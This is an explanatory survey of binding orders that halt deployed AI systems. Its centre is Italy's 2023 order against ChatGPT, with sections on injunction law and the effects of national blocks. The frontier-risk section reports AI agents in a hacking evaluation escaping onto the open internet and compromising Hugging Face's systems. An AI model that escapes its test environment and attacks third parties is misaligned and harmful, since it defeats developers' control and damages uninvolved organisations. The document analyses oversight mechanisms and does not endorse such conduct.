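# Emergency legal halts of deployed AI systems and what they achieved

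## What a legal halt is and how to judge one

A legal halt is a binding order or ruling that requires an artificial intelligence (AI) system already in use to stop, wholly or in part. Courts, regulators and government departments can all issue one. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, stopped the chatbot ChatGPT from handling Italian users' data in 2023. In June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using the two most capable models of the developer Anthropic. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Other halts have applied to welfare algorithms, facial recognition cameras and driverless taxis. Few of the laws behind these orders mention AI. Judges and officials have mostly relied on privacy law, export controls, vehicle permits and human rights law.

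Halts are uncommon. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) had two language models from rival laboratories classify 1,400 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported AI harms, and kept the 1,213 in which AI was central to the harm. In 972 of these, nothing stopped the system. Of the 241 that stopped, agencies or executives ordered 58 and courts 41, so a legal halt followed in about 8% of incidents. Companies withdrew 76 systems themselves, and platforms, cloud providers and automatic cut-offs stopped the rest. The counts are approximate because the two models agreed on what had stopped the system in only about 80% of cases before Perez resolved their differences. The catalogue is also less likely to include harms that a quick order quietly averted.

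### What does not count

A fine penalizes past conduct, and a company can pay it and carry on. According to FindLaw's *Injunction*, an injunction serves to prevent future harm rather than to compensate for past injury. Authorities often use both in one case, and the threat of a fine may be what makes a company comply with a halt.

Voluntary withdrawal is harder to separate from a legal halt. Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline within a day in 2016 because it was producing racist output, without being ordered to. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024) defines the abandonment of an algorithm as a decision "made from above", usually in response to "calls from below". Those calls can include a lawsuit. Carnegie UK's *New government technologies need more scrutiny* reports that public bodies have often cancelled automated decision systems after community opposition, legal action or investigative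 journalism. A withdrawal is still voluntary if an agency drops its system a week before a court hearing, even under heavy pressure from the plaintiffs, or if a company agrees to an official request that isn't legally binding.

A general ban differs from both because it applies to everyone, and the legislature examines no particular system. Minnesota has banned "nudification" technology, which generates realistic intimate body parts that were not in the original image. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, the ban took effect on 1 August 2026 with penalties of $500,000 per violation. It would become a legal halt once a court or official applied it to a named product.

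### The parts of a halt

An agency can usually order a halt immediately and answer to a court afterwards, but a court has to wait for someone to bring a case.

The order also needs a legal ground, which limits what the order can cover. For example, a privacy regulator can stop unlawful use of personal data, but it has no general power over a model with dangerous chemistry capabilities. Of the 41 court-ordered stops that Perez found, 28 rested on public law, such as constitutional or human rights claims, and 13 on private law, such as contract.

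A halt also depends on who must obey it. Digital halts often go wrong because the party a court can bind may not be the one that holds the system or file. If a judge orders one company to delete a file, copies elsewhere survive.

A legal halt may apply to a kind of data processing, a service, a public programme, the model itself or a single feature. When the US road safety regulator recalled two million Teslas in December 2023 over their Autosteer function, every car stayed on the road and the remedy was a software update that added driver alerts and restrictions. Two months earlier, California had suspended the permits of the robotaxi company Cruise after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. The suspension took the company's whole driverless service off the state's streets.

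Finally, a halt can end because of a time limit, a repair or a court ruling. Article 66 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, lets a national authority act urgently on its own territory for at most three months (GDPR.eu, *General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR)*). The US aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019 with no return date, and lifted the order 20 months later, once it had specified the fixes each aircraft needed before flying. A court can cancel an order or grant a stay, which suspends the order while someone challenges it.

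### Interim, final and declaratory

An interim measure applies while a case or investigation is still undecided. The Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the US federal courts, describes two kinds used in American courts. A temporary restraining order is for emergencies, and a judge can grant it without hearing the other side. *Explaining preliminary injunction* (Rijo, 2026) adds that in federal court the order expires after 14 days unless the judge extends it or the other side consents. A preliminary injunction follows notice and a hearing and normally lasts until the case is decided. A final, or permanent, injunction usually comes after a trial, as part of the judgment.

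A preliminary injunction may turn out to be a mistake, so the judge can require the party that wins it to post a bond to cover the other side's losses. On 9 March 2026, a federal court barred the AI company Perplexity from running agents (AI programs that act on a user's behalf) inside password-protected Amazon accounts. Perplexity asked the court to make Amazon post a $1 billion bond, and the court refused. The court also stayed its order for seven days, so Amazon's win did not stop the agents immediately.

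A declaratory ruling states what is unlawful but orders nobody to act. The Dutch ruling against SyRI, a system for detecting welfare fraud, took this form. Such a ruling counts as a legal halt if the system stops because of it. *The Myth of the Mild Declaratory Judgment* (Bray, 2014) disputes lawyers' usual view that a declaratory judgment is milder than an injunction. It argues that the reasons usually given (no command, no penalty for disobedience, less force in later lawsuits) do not match how people actually use the two remedies. Unlike a declaration, an injunction lets the court keep supervising the parties, which is especially useful when a system's owner can rewrite its software overnight. A declaration, however, is sometimes available earlier in a dispute.

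### The American test for a preliminary injunction

Before granting a preliminary injunction, a US federal court asks four questions:

1. Is the plaintiff likely to win the case?
2. Without the order, is the plaintiff likely to suffer irreparable harm, meaning harm that money cannot put right later?
3. Does the balance of hardships between the two sides favour the plaintiff?
4. Is an injunction in the public interest?

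The Supreme Court gave the modern statement of the test in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.* (2008). Environmental groups had sued to stop the US Navy from training with sonar off southern California because of the danger to whales and dolphins. The trial judge first banned the sonar outright. An appeals court thought the ban too broad, so the judge replaced it with six restrictions, including a complete shutdown whenever a marine mammal came within 2,200 yards. The Navy challenged two of the six and won.

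The Supreme Court held that irreparable harm must be likely, not merely possible. It also held that the Navy's need for realistic training outweighed even a probable injury to the animals, and it gave great weight to what senior officers said about that need. Someone who wants to stop an AI model because of what it might do will therefore struggle to show irreparable harm, and a government that invokes national security will have an advantage when the court weighs the hardships to each side and the public interest. But the majority also thought it relevant that the Navy had trained like this for 40 years and was not starting "a new type of activity with completely unknown effects" on the environment. That remark could help someone seeking to halt a newly released AI model, which is closer to that description than the Navy's training was.

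Some courts are less strict. The federal appeals court that covers California, where many AI companies are based, held in 2011 that serious questions about the merits can be enough if the hardships tip sharply towards the plaintiff, as Rijo notes. According to the Federal Judicial Center, a party seeking a preliminary injunction in Britain, Israel or Poland needs only a credible claim of infringement.

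A company that wants an injunction against a regulator or a statute has to answer the same four questions, and it can lose because it waited too long. Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the Minnesota ban nearly three months after the governor signed it, and asked for a restraining order three days before it took effect. The judge refused the order because of that delay. On 4 September 2026 he also refused a preliminary injunction, citing xAI's lack of diligence and the absence of irreparable harm, and finding "without hesitation" that the equities favoured the state, as Law360 reports in *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*. xAI has appealed.

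### Three yardsticks

**Speed** has three components. Time to order is the number of days from the event that raised the alarm to the order to stop. Time to effect runs from the order to when the system stops. Time to final judgment runs from the order to the ruling that settles the case. If no interim order comes first, the judgment is the order, and time to order includes the whole lawsuit. Time to order can vary greatly depending on which event counts as the alarm. American regulators grounded the 737 MAX three days after the second of two crashes to which its flight-control software had contributed, but 135 days after the first.

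**Targeting** is measured by the share of what the order stopped that had caused the problem (precision) and the share of the problem that the order stopped (recall). Shutting down everything gives perfect recall but often very low precision, and courts notice when an order is too broad. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, the US Department of the Interior suspended deepwater drilling for six months. A judge blocked what he called a "blanket moratorium, with no parameters", because the department had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. Perez recounts that the department then withdrew the order and issued another to the same effect.

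**Effectiveness** covers whether the target complied, whether anyone got round the halt, whether the system changed for good, and whether the people it had harmed received anything. A target can comply in name only. When a US court ordered Apple to let app developers link to outside payment pages, Apple allowed the links but charged commission on purchases made through them and added a warning screen that the court found was designed to deter users. The court held Apple in contempt.

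An invented case shows how the measures relate to each other. A medical chatbot holds 50,000 conversations a day in one country. About 1,000 of them are about medicine doses for children, which the chatbot often gets wrong. The same model answers another 500 such questions a day in a pharmacy chain's app. On 2 March 2025 a hospital reports that a child has been poisoned. On 12 March the health regulator, which does not know about the pharmacy app, orders the chatbot's owner to suspend the whole service, and the owner does so on 15 March. About 100 of the 1,000 people who ask about children's doses each day still reach the chatbot through foreign connections. On 20 April the regulator lets the chatbot return with a filter that refuses questions about children's doses. On 12 September 2026 a court rules that the regulator should have suspended only the answers about doses.

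| Yardstick | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Time to order | 10 days |
| | Time to effect | 3 days |
| | Time to final judgment | 549 days |
| Targeting | Share of what stopped that caused the problem | 1,000 of 50,000, or 2% |
| | Share of the problem that the order covered | 1,000 of 1,500, or 67% |
| Effectiveness | Compliance | Full, from 15 March |
| | Workarounds | 100 of 1,000, which cuts the 67% to 60% |
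| | Lasting change | A filter on the chatbot, nothing in the pharmacy app |
| | Redress | None for the child |

Thirteen days is quick for a regulator, but in that time the chatbot held 13,000 more conversations about children's doses. The final judgment came almost 17 months after the service resumed. In practice, the interim order was the whole remedy, including the part the court later found excessive.

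### Frontier risk

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models of its time. Frontier risk is the risk of very large harm from such a model, for example through cyberattacks, weapons or loss of human control. A 2025 California statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), puts figures on a similar idea. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades the control of its developer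 or user. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The statute does not give any authority the power to order the model stopped.

Speed matters more for frontier harms because they may arrive all at once, and an order that comes afterwards prevents nothing. In the chatbot case, each day of delay does roughly as much harm as the last, so an order on day 13 still prevents the harm of day 14. Perez considers courts and agencies least equipped for a catastrophe that unfolds faster than they can act. Even finding the right party can take too long. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents being tested for their hacking ability found a way onto the open internet, and 700 of them compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing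 where it came from. OpenAI needed four days to trace the attack to its own agents, and until then no court would have known to send the company an order.

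## Italy's 2023 order against ChatGPT

The Garante took ten days to order ChatGPT to stop, and OpenAI withdrew the service from Italy within another day. OpenAI restored it four weeks later with new privacy controls, several of which it extended to the rest of Europe. The Garante fined OpenAI 19 months after the order, but a court later cancelled the fine.

### From the leak to the return

On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations and exposed the names, email addresses and partial card details of some paid subscribers. According to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the decision in which the authority fined OpenAI, the exposure lasted nine hours and affected 1.2% of the subscribers active during that time. OpenAI counted 440 people in Italy whose data might have leaked.

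OpenAI fixed the bug the same day. On 23 March it reported the leak to Ireland's data protection authority, because it was about to set up an Irish subsidiary and assumed that the authority would tell its European counterparts. It wrote to the affected users on 24 March. The Garante learned of the leak from the press.

On 30 March the Garante's president, Pasquale Stanzione, signed order no. 112 on his own. The authority's four-member board normally makes such decisions, but an internal rule cited in the order (Garante Privacy, 2023) lets the president act alone if a matter is too urgent to convene the board in time. A measure adopted this way lapses unless the board ratifies it at its first possible meeting, within 30 days at most. The order bound OpenAI as soon as the company received it. Disobeying it carried a fine and a prison sentence of three months to two years.

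The Garante announced the order on 31 March. Liguori and Foco (2023) report in *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation of the processing* that OpenAI responded by geoblocking Italy. Cyprus Mail (2023) dates the block to March, so it came at most one day after the order.

OpenAI offered a meeting by email on 3 April, and its managers spoke to the board by video on 5 April. The company then asked the Garante to revoke the order in letters of 6 and 7 April. The board ratified it on 8 April, at what AGI's *ChatGPT, il Garante inizia l'esame delle proposte di OpenAi* (2023) calls an extraordinary meeting. On 11 April the board issued order no. 114, which set nine conditions. The board promised to suspend the halt as soon as OpenAI had met the first seven, and gave the company until 30 April. ChatGPT returned on 28 April.

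| Event | Date | Days from the order |
|---|---|---|
| Data leak | 20 March 2023 | 10 before |
| Order no. 112 | 30 March 2023 | 0 |
| ChatGPT offline in Italy | By 31 March 2023 | At most 1 |
| Board ratifies the order | 8 April 2023 | 9 |
| Order no. 114 sets conditions | 11 April 2023 | 12 |
| ChatGPT returns | 28 April 2023 | 29 |
| Decision no. 755 imposes a fine | 2 November 2024 | 583 |
| Court suspends the fine | 21 March 2025 | 722 |
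| Court annuls the decision | 18 March 2026 | 1,084 |

Stanzione issued order no. 112 ten days after the leak, but he did not mention the leak in it. He relied on faults that ChatGPT had had since its release on 30 November 2022. Measured from then, the order took 120 days.

### Why an order about data stopped a whole service

Article 58 of the GDPR gives data protection authorities investigative powers, such as demanding information from a company, and corrective powers. Article 58(2)(f), one of the corrective powers, allows an authority to impose "a temporary or definitive limitation including a ban on processing". Stanzione used it to impose a temporary limitation pending an investigation. He did not find that the model was dangerous in general, and his order covered only the personal data of people in Italy.

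Processing, however, means almost anything a company does with personal data, including collecting and storing it. ChatGPT cannot answer a message without receiving it, and OpenAI also kept account details, usage logs and the conversations themselves, which it used for further training unless the user objected. OpenAI therefore could not serve people in Italy once it was barred from processing their data. Il Foglio (2023) concluded at the time that the Garante had in practice ordered that ChatGPT's interface no longer be accessible from Italy.

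The order also covered people who had never used ChatGPT. OpenAI later told the Garante that more than 99% of its initial training data came from public sources, such as the web archive Common Crawl, and that it could not exclude personal information in advance. Geoblocking did not protect these people, because a user in Paris could still ask about someone in Milan and the model would answer from whatever it had learned about that person.

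Taken literally, the order might have required OpenAI to find and isolate Italians' data in its training sets, or to withdraw the model everywhere if it couldn't. The Garante never insisted on this. Its statement of 12 April, Garante Privacy's *ChatGPT* (2023), treated ending the halt as a matter of making the service accessible from Italy again. The geoblock therefore stopped many harmless conversations but did not address one of the Garante's main complaints, which was about training on the data of non-users.

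### What OpenAI had to change

The Garante imposed the conditions under another corrective power, point (d) of the same paragraph, which lets an authority tell a company how to bring its processing into line with the law. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) sets out all nine conditions. The responses below come from the 2024 decision.

| Condition | Deadline | What OpenAI did | Result |
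|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Publish a notice explaining training on personal data, for non-users as well | 30 April | Added the information to its privacy policy and help pages | Met |
| 2. Let people object to the use of data about them obtained from third parties | 30 April | Published an online form | Met |
| 3. Let people correct false data about them, or erase it if correction is impossible | 30 April | Took requests by form and email, but was still researching correction | In part |
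| 4. Show the privacy notice before sign-up and to returning users | 30 April | Linked it from the home, login and sign-up pages and added a window for returning users | Met |
| 5. Stop relying on contract as the legal basis for training on users' data | 30 April | Chose "legitimate interest" | Met |
| 6. Let users keep their conversations out of training | 30 April | Offered an opt-out form | Met |
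| 7. Ask users in Italy their age and exclude minors | 30 April | Blocked under-13s, but admitted older children who declared parental consent | In part |
| 8. Submit a plan for real age checks, to start by 30 September | 31 May | Listed five options, then chose a contractor on 29 September | In part |
| 9. Run an information campaign, with content agreed with the Garante | 15 May | Ran newspaper items without agreement | Not met |

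OpenAI chose legitimate interest as its legal ground under condition 5. This ground lets a company use personal data without consent if its reasons for doing so outweigh the interests of the people concerned. The Garante had allowed OpenAI to choose either consent or legitimate interest, but reserved the right to examine the choice later.

The Garante accepted less than condition 7 required. Its statement of 12 April required new users from Italy to declare that they were over 18, but the age gate it accepted from OpenAI later that month also let in anyone aged 13 or over who claimed to have a parent's permission. The Garante had some reason to accept this, since condition 8 allowed for teenagers with parental consent. But the gate did not verify ages, so a child could pass it by typing a false date of birth.

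OpenAI later hired the company Yoti to verify users' ages. Yoti's methods included estimating age from a selfie, with an average error of 1.79 years, and scanning an identity document. After a short trial, OpenAI added a credit card check.

The information campaign went badly. On 15 May, the day of the deadline, the newspaper *La Repubblica* carried an interview with OpenAI's chief technology officer, and OpenAI bought space in that paper and *La Stampa*. It also put up a web page and proposed an educational video. The Garante had asked to agree the content beforehand and had specified that the campaign include radio and television. It objected strongly on 18 May. OpenAI then offered to add broadcasts, but the Garante replied in June that the plans fell below expectations. OpenAI later called the episode a misunderstanding and said it had no marketing department at the time.

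OpenAI responded in 17 days to the seven conditions it had to meet before ChatGPT could return to Italy. For the two that fell due after the return, it ran one campaign, which the Garante rejected, and chose an age checking company the day before the checks were supposed to start. The Garante's loss of leverage after the return probably explains at least part of this difference, though those two conditions were also the most expensive and technically awkward.

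### What reached users outside Italy

The Garante had demanded tools "at least" for people connecting from Italy, but OpenAI offered some of them more widely. It gave users across the European Union a form for objecting to training on their data, and the Garante reported, in a statement quoted by ANSA (2023), that some of the new information also reached people outside Europe. Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy’s Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT* also lists an opt-out from training for all European users. OpenAI's assessment of the Yoti system, however, covered only users in Italy.

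How much of this did the halt cause? Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) credits the ban with the privacy notice, the training opt-out and the age checks, and argues that OpenAI would not have made such changes voluntarily. That is too generous on one point. By OpenAI's own account, users could ask for their conversations to be kept out of training from the day ChatGPT launched, and an online form for the purpose had existed since February 2023. For non-users the evidence is much better. At its hearing in 2024 OpenAI confirmed that they had no way to opt out at first, and that it created one after the Garante intervened. The same company told the Garante that its guidance had improved how the models handled personal data. (It was hoping to avoid a fine when it said this, so some politeness is to be expected.)

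### Could it have waited?

In the order, Stanzione listed the violations and concluded that the conditions for acting alone were satisfied, but he gave no specific reason why the board could not meet first. Within days, a contributor to a mailing list at the Polytechnic University of Turin complained that the reasons for such extraordinary urgency were neither known nor stated. Antonio (2023), another contributor who gave only a first name, replied that the leak was probably the reason, since the Garante had mentioned it in the press release.

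AGI's *"Raccolta illecita di dati", dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (2023) reports that the announcement of the order mentioned the leak, and in 2024 the Garante described press coverage of the leak as the origin of the investigation. But the leak was a weak reason for haste, because OpenAI had corrected the bug ten days before the order and had already told the people concerned. Stopping ChatGPT on 30 March could not recover the leaked data or prevent that bug from exposing more.

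The reasons in the order itself were of a different sort:

- OpenAI gave people no information about how it collected and used their data.
- It had no adequate legal basis for training on that data.
- ChatGPT sometimes produced false information about real people.
- Nothing checked users' ages, although OpenAI's own terms set a minimum of 13, so younger children could receive answers quite unsuitable for them.

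All of these problems were continuing, and every day of operation added to them. The best argument for the Garante is that an authority shouldn't need a fresh accident before it acts against unlawful processing that involves children. Consistent with this view, the Garante said on 12 April that the urgency would end once OpenAI met the conditions. However, the problems were also continuing in January and February. A continuing violation justifies stopping the service at some point, but it does not explain why the Garante's four members, who met nine days after the order, could not meet before it.

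The Garante can also be criticised for ordering the halt before questioning OpenAI. On 4 April, five days after the order, it asked how ChatGPT worked, what users were told and how the leak had happened. An authority may have to act before it understands a system, particularly if the danger is growing quickly, but ChatGPT had been public for four months, and the Garante could have requested information in February with little downside.

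The Garante had already used the same power on 2 February 2023 against Luka, the American company behind Replika, a chatbot that acts as a virtual friend or partner. It ordered Luka to stop processing the data of people in Italy, citing the lack of age checks, sexual content in replies to children and the risk to emotionally fragile users. Those dangers were closely connected to Replika's purpose, so the urgency was easier to understand than in the ChatGPT order eight weeks later. As in the ChatGPT case, the Garante imposed a fine long after the order, fining Luka €5 million in April 2025.

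Stanzione addressed whether a nationwide halt was proportionate. He reasoned that the limit had to cover everyone's data because ChatGPT could not tell children from adults. An order that protected only children would have been impossible to carry out. But it does not follow that the service had to stop. On 30 March, the Garante could have used point (d) to order an age question and a proper privacy notice within, say, two weeks while ChatGPT stayed online. The age gate it accepted in April relied on whatever age the user typed, so the halt itself protected children only while it was in force.

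The counterargument is that the halt gave the Garante bargaining power. OpenAI had fewer than 400 employees in early 2023 and, as it told the Garante, was answering questions from many data protection authorities at once. Losing Italy led OpenAI to prioritize the Garante, and it wrote to the regulator within four days. No other authority obtained a comparable set of changes that spring. It is impossible to know whether a deadline backed by fines would have worked as well, though the fate of the information campaign gives reason to doubt it.

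OpenAI cooperated but did not concede that it had broken the law. DataGuidance (2023) reports that in April 2023 OpenAI promised more transparency while maintaining that it already complied with data protection law. In its later defence, it argued that ChatGPT was not aimed at children, that neither Italian law nor the GDPR required age verification, and that it had accepted conditions 7 and 8 voluntarily. It also said that it had received no complaints between November 2022 and March 2023, and inferred that users had suffered no harm. That inference is shaky because people can hardly complain about a use of their data that nobody has told them about, and failing to tell them was one of the violations the Garante alleged.

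### A fine that did not last

The Garante continued its investigation after lifting the halt. It opened formal proceedings on 26 January 2024 and adopted decision no. 755 on 2 November, 583 days after the emergency order. It fined OpenAI €15 million because the company had not reported the leak to the Garante, had not identified a legal basis before it began training, had informed people poorly, had not checked ages and had not run the campaign required by condition 9. The Garante also ordered a new six-month campaign.

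OpenAI appealed to the Court of Rome (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). On 21 March 2025 the court confirmed that the appeal had automatically suspended the campaign. It also suspended the fine, provided that OpenAI put up a guarantee for the full amount. On 18 March 2026 the court annulled decision no. 755 in full.

The reason was the GDPR's one-stop-shop rule. If a company has its main or only EU establishment in one member state, that state's authority leads on data processing that affects people in several member states. If it has no EU establishment, each national authority has jurisdiction on its own territory. OpenAI had no EU establishment when ChatGPT launched. It incorporated an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, six days before the emergency order, but the Irish authority did not recognize that subsidiary as OpenAI's EU establishment until 15 February 2024, 20 days after the Garante opened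 its proceedings.

The Garante thought it could finish the case on violations that were already complete. For example, the GDPR gives a company 72 hours to report a data leak, so in the Garante's view OpenAI's failure to report was complete on 23 March 2023. Ongoing violations would pass to the Irish regulator, and the Garante sent it the files on those.

Judge Damiana Colla rejected this division. She relied on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities. Under that opinion, if a company sets up its main establishment in the EU while a case is pending, the case moves to the new lead authority. The Garante objected that the Board had been discussing violations that continue over time. The judge answered that the Board had written "mainly", which does not exclude other violations, and that the case moves unless the authority has adopted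 a final decision before the change. The Garante had opened its proceedings lawfully, but it had not adopted a final decision in time and should have handed them over in February 2024.

According to PPC Land (2026), the judge also reasoned that, under the Garante's approach, a court would have to examine the alleged violations just to determine who was entitled to investigate them. This argument is persuasive as a matter of procedure, but it has the uncomfortable consequence that a company already under investigation can move its case to another country by opening an office there. The judge made no finding that OpenAI had opened an office for that purpose.

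The judge did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the law. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) suggests that in practice the result "amounts to a defeat on the merits". That is a fair description of the result for the Garante, but the Irish authority can still take up the same questions. As of March 2026, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum, no other European authority had published a final decision on ChatGPT's launch period.

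The court annulled the fine and the campaign order, but not the emergency order of 30 March 2023, which was not under review. Its reasoning, if anything, supports the Garante's competence to issue the emergency order, because OpenAI did not yet have a lead authority in March 2023. The judgment leaves open whether urgency justified that order or whether it went too far.

### Acting fast after the Rome ruling

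A national authority can still issue an order like the Garante's 2023 order against ChatGPT if the company has no main establishment in the EU. In early 2025, the Garante limited the processing of Italian users' data by the two Chinese companies behind the chatbot DeepSeek (Garante Privacy, 2026).

When a company has its headquarters in Ireland, the Irish data protection authority ordinarily handles the case. It can act quickly, but the Italian authority cannot make it do so. In August 2024 the Irish authority went to the High Court to stop the social network X from training its chatbot Grok on European users' posts, and the case ended the next month when X agreed to stop permanently.

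A national authority can question whether a company's Irish office is a real headquarters. Zallone (2026), in *L'Europa val bene una birra*, points to a 2024 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, under which an office counts as the main establishment only if the company takes its decisions about personal data there, and the company has to prove it. If an American parent takes those decisions, the one-stop-shop does not apply and each national authority regains its own powers. That could matter a great deal for AI developers whose research and management are in California, but establishing where the decisions are taken requires time that an authority does not have in an emergency.

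The remaining route is Article 66 of the GDPR, which allows the three-month urgent measures mentioned earlier. An authority can use it to bypass the lead authority, but only in exceptional circumstances and if it sees an urgent need to protect people's rights. It must promptly send its reasons to the other authorities concerned, the European Data Protection Board and the European Commission. If it thinks final measures are also urgently needed, it can ask the Board for an urgent binding decision, which the Board must adopt within two weeks.

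Norway, which applies the GDPR although it is outside the EU, used this procedure against Meta. On 14 July 2023 its data protection authority banned the company from using behavioural data to target advertising at people in Norway for three months from 4 August. When Meta continued, the authority fined it one million kroner a day from 14 August. The authority then went to the Board, which on 27 October, 105 days after Norway issued its order, instructed the Irish authority to ban the practice across the European Economic Area. Norway's own ban had not stopped the processing in the meantime.

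If the events of March 2023 happened again, the Garante would therefore probably need Article 66 to stop ChatGPT on its own. The article's three-month limit would not have been a problem in 2023, since the halt lasted four weeks. The duty to give reasons might have been harder to meet, because Stanzione would have had to tell every other authority concerned why Italy could not wait for Ireland. He never explained why he had acted without waiting for his own board.

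## Blocking an AI service in one country: workarounds and costs

OpenAI carried out the Italian order itself by blocking users in Italy. A government can also have a service removed from app stores or tell internet providers to block it, which matters most when the company won't cooperate. None of these methods keeps out a determined user, but Italy's block did interrupt some people's work, and economists have tried to measure how much.

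### How a national block works

A device that connects to a website reveals its IP address, a number that usually indicates which country the device is in. A company that geoblocks a country looks up each visitor's address and refuses connections that appear to come from that country. It can apply the same check to its website, its app and the connections that other companies' software makes to its model. It can also look at where a customer's bank card or phone number was issued.

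People usually get around a geoblock with a virtual private network (VPN), which relays their traffic through a server in another country so that it appears to come from that country. Tor, a free network that passes traffic through several volunteers' computers, has a similar effect. A company can block addresses it knows belong to VPN services, but this also blocks people who use a VPN for ordinary reasons, such as working from home.

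Apple and Google run a separate app store for each country, so they can remove an app from one country's store and leave it in the others. Removal prevents new installations and updates, but it doesn't disable copies already on people's phones or block the website. Some users register with another country's store, and owners of Android phones can install an app from outside Google's store.

Internet providers can block an AI service without the company's help. The simplest method uses the domain name system (DNS), which translates a website's name into an IP address. The provider stops translating the blocked name. Users can get round this by choosing a different DNS service in their settings or by using a VPN. A provider can block the IP address instead, which is harder to avoid but less precise, because thousands of websites may share one address. In February 2024 Italy's anti-piracy system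 blocked an address belonging to Cloudflare, a company that delivers web pages for other sites, and cut off many sites that had nothing to do with piracy.

### What Italian programmers lost

Because ChatGPT became unavailable in Italy almost overnight, economists could treat the halt as a natural experiment. Most of them compared the change in Italy with the change over the same days in countries that still had ChatGPT. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that without the halt, Italy would have changed by the same amount as the other countries.

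The block briefly halved the rate at which some Italian programmers published releases, which are packaged versions of a program that other people can install. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared 1,786 Italian users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, with 6,407 users in Austria and France. On an average day, about 2.4% of the users who listed an employer or other organization on their profile published a release. Among the roughly 960 Italians in this group, the rate fell by 1.2 percentage points on 3 and 4 April, the first two working days of the block, which means roughly a dozen fewer people published a release each day. The difference had disappeared by the following days. Broader measures of the group's activity did not change significantly, and Italians without an affiliation showed no effect.

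A year later, the two economists replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which dropped the 50% figure. The new paper used data on more than 36,000 GitHub users, added Spain to the comparison, and covered four working days before the block and four after it began. Overall output did not change significantly, and the estimate makes a fall of more than about 4% in the share of users active on a given day unlikely. But the share of Italian users who closed an "issue" (a bug report or a request for a change) on a given day fell by 0.45 percentage points, against an average of 1.4%.

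Less experienced users, whose accounts dated from 2017 or later, were about 10% more likely to be active on the first two working days without ChatGPT, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that these users had been relying on wrong answers because they could not spot the errors. They cite a study of 517 programming questions in which 52% of ChatGPT's answers were wrong and readers overlooked the errors 39% of the time. They also concede that ChatGPT may simply have been a distraction.

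Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, found the opposite for beginners. They followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal for eight weeks before the block, four during it and four after. They counted new projects, code changes and proposals to merge code, and estimated that the block reduced this output by 6.4% in Italy. Output returned to normal once ChatGPT came back. Among beginners, defined as the quarter of users with the newest accounts, it fell by 15.2% and had not fully recovered four weeks after the block ended. More experienced users showed no significant change.

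Bonabi and colleagues attribute the conflict to the other study's four-day window, which they argue is too short to show the effect on software projects. But the short window can't fully explain it, because in their own weekly results the largest fall, about 8%, came in the first week of the block, the same week in which Kreitmeir and Raschky found no overall drop. In the second and third weeks the difference was not statistically significant. The two teams also used different comparison countries and different cutoffs for who counted as a beginner. Kreitmeir and Raschky mainly recorded whether a person was active on a given day, although they report similar results when they counted each action. It isn't yet clear whether losing ChatGPT hurt or helped inexperienced programmers.

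*Beyond Code* also reports that Italians took up 8.4% fewer new programming languages during the block, but the evidence is statistically weak. After the block, they reviewed and discussed other people's code 9.6% more than before it. Bonabi and colleagues attribute this to capacity that ChatGPT freed up. But Italians also had ChatGPT before the block, so its return alone doesn't explain why they would exceed their earlier level.

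### How many people got round it

Kreitmeir and Raschky also looked for signs of circumvention. They used a weighted combination of other EU countries to estimate what Italians would have done without the block. On Monday 3 April, Italian interest in VPNs on Google jumped by 52 points on a 100-point index, and it averaged 21 points above the estimate over the working week. The index measures relative interest, not the share of people searching. The jump faded within days, as one would expect if people found a VPN and stopped searching. Use of Tor "bridges", unlisted entry points to the network that are harder for firewalls to detect, rose by roughly 10%, while ordinary Tor use barely changed.

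These figures show that people tried to get round the block, but not how many succeeded. The economists had no daily data on VPN use, and someone who searches for a VPN may give up or already have one.

If many Italian programmers kept using ChatGPT through a VPN, the productivity studies also underestimate the effect of losing access to it. Bonabi and colleagues tried to rule this out by looking only at the first week, assuming that few people had adopted a VPN by then. But searches for VPNs peaked on the first working day of that week, which weakens this check.

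Substitutes also make the studies' results harder to interpret. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built with OpenAI's technology, still worked in Italy. Bonabi and colleagues found similar effects in programming languages that Copilot did and didn't support, which suggests that few people switched to it. They also say that no rival general chatbot was available in Italy at the time. Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude were unavailable, but Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on an OpenAI model, stayed online. The studies therefore measure the effect of losing one product while substitutes and workarounds were available.

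### What investors and analysts lost

*Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) tests whether the block hurt the share prices of Italian companies whose work ChatGPT could do or assist, mainly those in information and professional services. The study matched 228 listed Italian companies with 228 companies elsewhere in the EU and in Britain by industry, size and profitability. Between 31 March and 28 April, shares in the exposed Italian companies lost 8.7% relative to their matches, after allowing for how less exposed companies had fared. Younger and smaller companies did worse than older and larger ones.

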